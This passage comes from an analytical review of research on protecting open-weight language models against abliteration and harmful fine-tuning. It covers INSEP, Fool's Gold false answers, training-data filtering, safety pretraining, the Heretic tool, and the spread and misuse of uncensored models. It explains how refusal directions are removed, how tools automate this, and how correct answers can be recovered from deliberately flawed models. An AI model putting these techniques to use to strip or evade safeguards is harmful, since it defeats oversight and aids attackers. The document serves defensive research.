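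INSEP also repeatedly searches for the harmful and harmless prompts that are still easiest to separate and trains on those. Without this step, the two groups might overlap on average, but an attacker could still find a usable direction from a well-chosen sample of prompts.

Brugere and colleagues then compared seven defences, including INSEP and ART, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks were forms of abliteration and the fifth was prefilling. They calculated an overall score by multiplying 1 minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of its original MMLU score that the model kept. The quality measures were whether the model's text was coherent, whether it answered the question, and how rarely the model refused harmless requests.

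For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was about 0.075, the lowest quality measure was 0.936, and there was no loss on MMLU. The score was therefore about 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87, compared with 0.47 with no defence.

Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80. The next best defence was representation rerouting (the method behind circuit breakers) at 0.56, with ART just behind it. Undefended models scored 0.47, which was better than refusal-feature adversarial training at 0.39. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model.

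The harm score alone would have been misleading. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, gave one small Llama model an average harm score of just 0.003, but that model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

These are the broadest tests of abliteration defences so far, but the researchers designed both the tests and the winning defence. INSEP is the only defence tested that includes training against prefilling, one of the five attacks. This doesn't explain its lead on Qwen2.5-7B, where its average harm across the other four attacks is 0.09, compared with 0.36 for ART, the runner-up.

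A bigger concern is that the attacker's prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues say the defence also held when the attacker used a separate collection. They didn't test an attacker who uses training to search for a new direction on the defended model, and they didn't include TAR, SEAM or decoy directions in the comparison.

INSEP gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut harm under the worst form of abliteration from 0.83 to 0.15, but harm after a short fine-tuning attack was 0.72 with the defence and 0.73 without it.

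### Conceding the refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the stripped model unreliable. It trains a model so that, after abliteration, the model answers hazardous requests fluently but gets a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature. Like TAR, the method simulates the attack during training and computes part of the loss on the attacked model. Separate loss terms preserve the intact model's refusals and ordinary answers.

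He first used a harmless marker phrase in Qwen3-14B to check whether an attack could switch on a behaviour like this. When he trained the phrase into the simulated attacked state, the model wrote it in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. When he trained it in the ordinary way, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%.

Seven of the eight defended models met his criteria. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning an AI judge found that the procedure would fail as written. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defence. If a test measured only whether these models complied, the attack would appear almost completely successful.

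Extraction is still possible despite the errors. Russinovich sampled 64 answers to each request and combined the most common value for every critical detail. This recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests to Qwen3-14B (8.3%) and 15 of 24 to Qwen3.5-27B (62.5%), though both samples are small.

Fine-tuning the stripped Qwen3-14B on harmless data lowered its rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details it got right stayed at about 16%, because vague answers had replaced wrong ones. Training it on another stripped model's answers lowered the rate of fatal flaws to 30% and raised the share of correct details to 38%. The defence therefore depends on the attacker having no other good source of information. It also works only for a first release, since an attacker who can get an unprotected copy of the same model has no reason to use the protected one.

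### The cost to honest users

People who use the released model as intended should notice little difference. Accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols fell by about one percentage point on average across seven models. The effect was larger in gpt-oss-20b, which gave specific wrong answers about five percentage points more often even without an attack.

The risk is much greater for people who use a modified copy. A toxicologist might choose one because the original keeps refusing legitimate questions, and then get a confident false answer with no warning. After a refusal, the toxicologist would at least have known to look elsewhere.

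Such errors also spread beyond the subjects Russinovich trained on. When the stripped Qwen3-14B answered requests about other kinds of harmful procedure, 84% of its answers had fatal flaws by his corrected measure, compared with 21% without the defence. Accuracy on harmless questions can also fall. After abliteration, the defended gpt-oss-20b was almost ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary laboratory protocols than the undefended version.

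A failed procedure can still be dangerous, because a wrong temperature or ingredient could cause an accident. In an audit, Russinovich found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown how to make false answers reliably safe.

He also says that developers would have to disclose the defence and make a model's origin traceable. Disclosure wouldn't necessarily defeat the method, since knowing that many answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. But a warning on the original download page could easily miss someone who gets a renamed copy from a third party. Until that problem and the risk of accidents are better addressed, false answers seem a poor defence for a widely used model.

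### Why claims of durability are fragile

A developer who calls a safeguard durable is claiming that it will resist attacks nobody has tried yet. Testing 26 attacks can show that those 26 fail, but an attacker needs only one other attack that works.

Small changes to a test can reverse its result. Young makes this point about durability claims in general, and Kuo and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that simple variations on fine-tuning can break safeguards such as TAR. In Kuo and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, the rate of harmful answers was 50.4% with TAR, 73.4% with SEAM and 76.6% for the unprotected model. SEAM thus did little even against the kind of attack it was built for, although this test used a different mix of data from the original SEAM paper.

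Results for one model may not carry over to another either. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, circuit breakers held standard ablation to 1.1% on Llama-3-8B but only to 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. They used the Llama version published by its developers but trained the Qwen version themselves after trying only a few settings, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

A defence can score well on average and still fail against one attack. When Brugere and colleagues replaced each defence's average harm with its harm under the most successful attack, overall scores fell by 36% on average, though INSEP's fell by only 7%. The worst case is the better guide for open-weight models because the attacker chooses the method.

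Attackers can also adapt to a defence they know about. Russinovich therefore recalculated the refusal direction on each defended model instead of reusing the original model's, and searched for a stronger attack whenever the first failed to remove refusals. He cites a benchmark-scale evaluation in which fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering and existing defences worked less well as the attacks varied. Defences against abliteration offer little protection on their own if an attacker can fine-tune the model instead.

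## Models that never learned the hazardous material

Data filtering aims to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights, unlike most of the safeguards described so far. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific papers and instructions. All the models had the same architecture and saw the same amount of text, so any large difference in what they knew should come from the filter.

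The filter first searched every document for 6,178 terms typical of papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main phase this way. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and put back those it classified as safe.

One model, which the researchers call strongly filtered, was trained without any of the flagged documents. The weakly filtered model was also trained without them in the main phase, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

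O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but found that a model could get many of them right without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a "cloze" version, which presents each answer to the model separately and counts the one it rates most likely as its choice.

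| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. A likely reason for the difference is that a model that sees all four options can rule out some of them using general biology.

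The filtered models could also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more such questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The average score on MMLU and three other general tests fell by 0.5 points with the strong filter and rose by 1.8 with the weak one. Nearly all of that rise came from one reading test, so it probably isn't a real benefit of filtering.

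### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. According to O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training did.

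In a second test, which used only harmless Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores did not rise, while models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, ten harmless examples restored most of what RMU seemed to remove. This contrast is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to struggle more with finding good training text, citing the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP. That comparison probably overstates the difficulty, since the money also paid for writing the test, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. But the researchers note that hazardous material would be harder to collect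 than these fairly harmless substitutes.

The fine-tuning text also amounted to less than 0.06% of the models' earlier training data, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning on much more text would do. Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, told the University of Oxford that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim goes further than the results, because the fine-tuning did teach the models something.

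### Why stripping refusals would gain little

A model stripped of its safety training can share only what it knows. In his original announcement of the paper, part of a running collection of posts titled *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) argues that removing every safeguard from a model would probably gain an attacker little if the model had never learned the dangerous material.

The experiments support this argument but don't test it directly. The biology models had no chat or safety training, so they had no trained refusals to remove. The researchers never compared a filtered model before and after abliteration. They also tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through a project.

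Still, only a short inference is needed to extend these results to a chat model stripped of its refusals. The tests measured the knowledge of models that had not been trained to refuse, and abliteration puts a chat model in a similar position. Young reports that abliteration needs only a few hundred contrasting prompts. An edit calculated from how a model reacts to those prompts has no obvious way to add virology the model never learned.

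An attacker who strips a filtered model therefore still has to find the knowledge somewhere else.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

The internet may be the easiest place to find the hazardous material. An attacker can paste a document containing it into the prompt or give the model a search tool.

To test whether filtered models can use such text, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

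The 2025 paper played this down in a footnote, because people who can search for hazardous text could read it without a model's help. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had changed his mind. He wrote that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025, and that he now gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments, even though he knows how to code. He calls filtering alone "insufficient" for open-weight models and worries that his paper was too optimistic. His later view seems right, because an agent that can read a protocol, plan the work and fix mistakes helps much more than a search engine.

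### Rebuilding knowledge by reasoning

A reader of O'Brien's announcement objected that a filtered model, like one put through unlearning, might rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless science. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove either the science or the ability to reason, both of which make the model useful.

Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. They cite evidence that models can infer surprisingly general knowledge from scattered pieces in their training text. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments don't settle the question, since they tested small models mainly on recall.

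The objection is probably weaker for biology than for explosives, because much of what matters about a pathogen comes from experiments and can't easily be deduced. But a model that reasons better needs fewer facts to start from. O'Brien also expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

### Hazardous and harmless science overlap

In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword stage of the filter found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They warn that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't reveal, but expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

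Better classifiers may help less in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but tried to keep its general coding skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

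K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat the company's previous model. Nobody has independently verified the results, but if they are accurate, removing the refusals from such a model would expose considerable hacking ability.

Other developers' results are mixed too. O'Brien says Anthropic's work on filtering reached the same broad conclusion as his, while OpenAI reported negative results. Casper and colleagues also mention that one implementation was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest success depends on the details of the filter, but developers often don't publish how much they removed. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole field of science works better than filtering out a narrow topic within it.

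### The cost of starting again

Filtering adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Even the version that used the classifier throughout added only 0.83%.

Filtering the training data is much more expensive for a model that already exists, because the developer has to train it again. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* study were small by current standards, but each took about 15,632 processor-hours to train, or roughly five days on 128 processors, and the contract for all the training runs cost $476,000. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may learn only at the end of a long run that the filter didn't work, and then have to start over.

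### Putting safe behaviour into pretraining

Safety pretraining also changes the main training run, but it aims to teach safe behaviour. In their version, Maini and colleagues (2025) kept only text that classifiers rated as safe, rewrote unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, added "metatags" that label harmful content, and included conversations in which the model refuses.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested which of these ingredients help refusals survive abliteration. They used six versions of one model with 1.7 billion parameters and four ordinary open-weight models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration, and GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

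The version with every ingredient resisted abliteration best and still refused most harmful prompts afterward. Adding either metatags or refusals to the safe text and rewritten passages also helped. The version with only safe text and rewritten passages had refused more harmful prompts than any other before abliteration, but it lost many of those refusals.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining ingredients spreads safety signals more widely through the model, which makes them harder to remove with a single edit. They also call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions was trained that way. The closest comparison is probably the standard chat version of the same model, which had no safety pretraining and lost many of its refusals.

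This study is a weak basis for generalising because it used only 50 prompts and has no error bars. If a model refuses 40 of the prompts, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The judge also checked only whether the model refused.

The attack may also have been weak. It had no effect on Qwen3-14B, but Russinovich removed the refusals from a model of the same name in his work on false answers. Agnihotri and colleagues say they subtracted each group's average activation before looking for the refusal direction. That would erase the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, which is the direction Arditi and colleagues used. Safety pretraining might therefore do worse against a standard attack.

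The model's small size is another concern, though perhaps not the main one. Young cites a comparison of 24 open models in which safety training method and architecture predicted how well abliteration worked, but size did not.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers.

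These results look different from those on biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. A model can learn a tendency from almost any text and can act on it without specific facts. This explanation fits both sets of results, though it rests on a few small models. If it is correct, filtering can limit the hazardous knowledge in a model whose safety training has been stripped, but can't do much to prevent the stripping.

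### Could an attacker use filtering in reverse?

In principle, someone could train a model on data with no safety-related text, so that it never learned to refuse. None of these studies tried this, so the reasons to doubt that it would be worthwhile are inferred from published costs.

An attacker who trains a model from scratch does not need to filter out safety text, because skipping safety training already avoids most refusals. A few might remain, because models also learn some refusal behavior from ordinary text, but they would be easy to remove afterwards.

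Training a model without the hazardous material also costs far more than editing a finished one. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $31,000. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning away the refusals of a model ten times as large, and Young reports that abliteration takes a single graphics processor.

The attacker would also end up with a worse model. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. Matching the best open-weight models would take far more computation, and an organisation that could afford it wouldn't need to strip the safeguards from anyone else's model.

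Filtering training data favours defenders more than the other removal methods do, because it adds less than 1% to the cost of a training run the developer needs anyway, while an attacker would have to pay for the whole run.

A more realistic misuse would be to run the filter's classifier to collect hazardous documents instead of discarding them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the text that their classifier had removed.

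## Heretic and the spread of models without refusals

Someone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one that somebody else has already edited. Thousands are available for free, and many of their makers used Heretic, the automated tool that got past refusal-feature adversarial training in tests by Muhamed and colleagues.

### From a research finding to an automated tool

Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper showed that projecting one direction out of a model's weights ends most refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) credits Maxime Labonne with popularizing the edit as "abliteration" in 2024. Early users had to choose by hand where in the model to measure the direction and how strongly to remove it. Young notes that the results depended on those choices, and that tools varied widely in how much they damaged models' abilities. Hobbyists then published variants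 meant to limit the damage, mostly in blog posts with little testing.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic in 2025. The program tries many versions of the edit and scores each on how often the edited model still refuses harmful requests and how much it differs from the original model on harmless ones. Users don't need to know what a refusal direction is.

The default method in Heretic 2.0, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), no longer uses a refusal direction. It changes the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, while processing harmless requests almost as before. Young points out that defences built around the refusal direction may be less useful against ARA.

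Automation reduced the skill needed to remove refusals more than it reduced the cost. Lermen and colleagues had already removed them cheaply from a large model in 2023, but they were researchers who knew how to fine-tune one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, that removing guardrails used to take a senior data scientist. Journalists used Heretic to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, for The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), an article from the Financial Times. Weidmann told them he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

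Ten minutes is surprisingly quick for a model with 70 billion parameters. Young's direction-based searches took a median of 18 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, for models less than half that size. A shorter search could explain the difference, but it might also leave more refusals in place. Schwartz also says a laptop costing about $400 is enough, which can only be true of small models.

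### Who counts, and what they count

Nobody has a complete count of stripped models, and the published figures measure different things. WXXI News reported the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Weidmann gave the Financial Times a figure for models made with his tool. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggest a model has lost its safeguards. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how models and datasets derive from one another, then used a classifier to infer which models lack safeguards.

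| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | about 600 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, according to its developer | over 3,500 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model repositories with matching keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models without effective safeguards | 11,598 |

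Lin and colleagues report the highest number because they used the broadest definition. The most downloaded model in their collection, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which never had safeguards to remove. About three-quarters of the collection consists of compressed copies. Of the 11,598 models, 548, or under 5%, had been abliterated.

That figure fits with the roughly 600 abliterated models that WXXI News reports for 2024, so the tenfold rise since then is probably real. The same article cites research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showing that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber models whose makers removed the guardrails in other ways.

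Sokhansanj's keywords included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay", which describes many models that haven't had their refusals removed. A keyword search also misses any model whose maker removed its refusals but doesn't advertise it.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 models with their refusals removed. On average, they complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its labels for whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of 300 sampled answers. The five unmodified models weren't paired one for one with the 20 modified ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the original models.

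Lin and colleagues report that all 84 models they sampled from their collection were indeed uncensored. These models answered 69.3% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23.1% for models with safeguards, so a model described as "uncensored" evidently may still refuse some requests.

Downloads are even harder to interpret than numbers of models. Weidmann says people have downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the repositories in his survey, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time. Totals can also be too low, because Sokhansanj had no download data for 837 repositories and Hugging Face can't count copies that people pass to each other.

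### From downloads to harm

Evidence of misuse comes mostly from what users say online, because developers can't see what people ask a model that runs on a private computer. A download doesn't show that anyone asked a harmful question or that anyone was hurt.

WXXI News gave several examples involving models without refusals. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about such models, but they don't show that a stripped model helped anyone carry out an attack.

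Lin and colleagues searched more systematically for services built on uncensored models. They found 188 candidate web applications, identified the underlying models of 65, and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored model. The most common service was sexual role-play, which 37 of them offered. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The researchers class all sexual role-play as malicious. This seems too broad, because much of it is presumably lawful fiction for adults. But some of it clearly is not, such as the prompts involving child sexual abuse that one role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly offered. The service had rules against such prompts, but some users found ways around them.

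Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32, or 0.2%, that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished applications, and in the other 12, experienced users advised people on building their own. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who hid which model they used. On GitHub, they found 229 applications built on uncensored models and considered 14 of them malicious.

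Mainstream hosting services seem to offer few uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies.

The Financial Times and Alice tested what models would answer after their refusals were removed. According to The Irish Times, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories of child sexual abuse. The stories are harmful in themselves, but the article doesn't show that the instructions or the code would work.

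Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement abliterated models give than about the information they provide. He told WXXI News that some of these models respond to the idea of making a bomb with cheerful praise, and that this could push an isolated person further. His concern rests on demonstrations rather than a controlled study, but tests of technical knowledge would not detect this kind of harm.

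### Are newer models harder to strip?

Weidmann says that removing a refusal direction is usually enough to strip refusals from older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. If he is right, safety training may be getting more durable. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. He edited all ten in Heretic with the same search budget and limit on drift from the original. He then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

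The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the last pair.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
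| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The model pairs show no uniform trend. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account best. Its two models refused about equally often before editing. Direction-based removal left far more refusals in the newer model, while ARA worked about equally well on both. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the account, because the newer model kept many more refusals than the older one after ARA.

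A model's refusal rate before editing is a poor guide to how well its safeguards will last, as the Mistral pair shows. The newer model refused 73.6% of requests before editing, compared with 55.7% for the older one. After direction-based removal, their refusal rates averaged about 13% and 14%.

Some results depend on which requests a researcher uses. Gemma's small increase after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. The newer model refused those 49 points more often than the older one, but refused requests from the public test sets 7 points less often.

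The results also depend on the method. One direction-based edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of requests, slightly more than before the edit, while ARA left it refusing 0.6%. Anyone who had tried only the direction-based edit would have concluded that Gemma 4's refusals were very hard to remove.

Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models, which is the study's main weakness. Heretic's search involves chance, so he repeated it on the two smallest models to see how much the results varied. The refusal rate changed in all ten repeats, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The 14-point difference after ARA in that pair fell to zero. When Young allowed for this variation, only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal remained clear under both statistical assumptions he tried. Nobody checked the judge's labels by hand, though a second automatic judge gave a similar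 result for OLMo.

Young's figures also show only what one limited search achieved. He tested some edited models that other people had published, and one version of the newer OLMo model refused 0.7% of requests, compared with 10.8% for the best of his own. Its average score on ability tests was within a point of the original's. So even the model that most clearly resisted editing in the study resisted only particular methods, and someone else was able to remove nearly all of its refusals.

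### Willing but not always able

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) distinguished willingness from ability by asking models to insert a security flaw into safe Python programs. The flaw, SQL injection, lets an attacker send commands to a database through ordinary user input. The researchers wanted examples for training software that detects such flaws, but models often refused to write them.

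They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialized in programming, on programs from two collections:

| Parameters | Refusals before abliteration | Flaw inserted after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 73% on one collection, 5% on the other | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

Abliteration reduced refusals to zero or nearly zero in all three models. The smallest model had rarely refused before, so its failures must mostly come from a lack of ability. The largest went from refusing every request to succeeding on nearly all of them. This fits the argument from data filtering that removing refusals can expose what a model knows but can't add to it.

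The task was rather easy, however. The request named the flaw and told the model how to introduce it, so a high score doesn't show that a model could find or exploit a flaw in real software. The researchers also inspected only programs that at least one automatic checker had flagged, so if every checker missed a flaw, they counted the attempt as a failure.

Getting past refusals can itself make a model less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used attacks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model:

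tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

If a model gets 90% of questions right before an attack and 45% right after it, the tax is 50%. Accuracy after the attack covers only questions the model answers, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

The researchers also wanted to test safety training that a developer had already given a model. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve dangerous things such as bombs, without changing the answers. They also wrote versions with harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form, so that a wrong answer to the bomb version was unlikely to come from strange wording alone.

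The tax varied greatly even among attacks that were equally good at preventing refusals. It reached 92% for attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, but was small for one that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. None of the eight attacks was abliteration, but its tax is probably much lower, because the largest losses came from attacks that substantially reword the request and abliteration doesn't change the request.

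Young's results support this. He tested 42 edited models on knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming, and their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But a modified method that removed more refusals from Gemma 4 lowered the model's average score by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test by 53 points. Heretic's limit on drift didn't prevent this because it measures only the first token of each answer, and a model can begin normally and then write much worse code.

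### Changes unrelated to refusing

Tests of ability can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła looked for such changes with a task that none of the models refused. Each model received the same news, analysis and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and had to predict whether the share price would rise or fall that week. The accuracy of such predictions is close to chance, so a consistent difference between models reflects their inclinations more than their skill.

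One researcher compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with abliterated versions of each, both made by the same person. Each of the four models made five predictions a week for each of 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Neither abliterated model predicted the market more accurately than its original.

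Fafuła found that both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when he asked them to criticize their own decisions. The edited Qwen also gave considerably higher confidence ratings than the original, but the edited Gemma gave slightly lower ones. A loss of general caution along with refusals would therefore explain only part of the effect of abliteration on these models.

This draft by an independent researcher covers one task and the work of one person who abliterates models. Of the three predictions he registered in advance, only the one about optimism held up as planned. He found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, so he discarded all the results from that model and collected them again with the correct file. Someone who downloads an edited model may therefore get accidental changes along with the intended one.

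If the optimism is real, it matters most for people who want a stripped model for legitimate work. A company might choose one to avoid needless refusals in security research and then use it to assess investments or risks. The usual tests of refusals and ability would not detect the shift in the model's judgement.

### The dispute over Heretic

Weidmann told WXXI News that AI models are tools for processing and finding information, much like search engines, and that criminals use them because they are tools. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

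The search engine comparison is the weakest of these arguments because it doesn't account for the hands-on help from AI agents that made O'Brien more pessimistic about open-weight models. The argument about power is harder to dismiss, because developers can always run their own models without the restrictions they impose on everyone else. But it supports giving unrestricted models to everybody, including people planning attacks, so it holds only if the harm those people do stays small as open models improve. NPR's 2026 report on Heretic put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

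Weidmann's critics stress how easy it has become to remove a model's refusals. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told The Irish Times that this once took someone fairly well informed and persistent, but that an average person can now do it. He also worries that filtering the training data could leave a model with too little knowledge to detect malicious use. Barez and colleagues have a similar worry about unlearning.

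In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models that NCITE had organized. One of them, the Republican Andy Ogles, was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", according to WXXI News. The surveys, however, found thousands of these models on a website that anyone can search. The public can find them more easily there than on a black market, but lawmakers also have an obvious company to regulate.

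Lin and colleagues want Hugging Face to look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them. When they checked, the site had marked only 16.5% of the models in their collection as unsuitable for some audiences. They also want companies that sell training services to vet the data customers use. Vetting might catch some harmful fine-tuning but would do little about abliteration.

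Stricter moderation could make casual use less common, because the supply depends on a few people. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads he tracked. Determined users would still have alternatives. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were also on other platforms, and Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

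Developers have the most control before they release a model. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told The Irish Times that Meta doesn't release models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Pre-release evaluations of open-weight models can be informative only if they include versions without refusals, since anyone can make one within hours of release.

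## Refusal removal used by evaluators and developers

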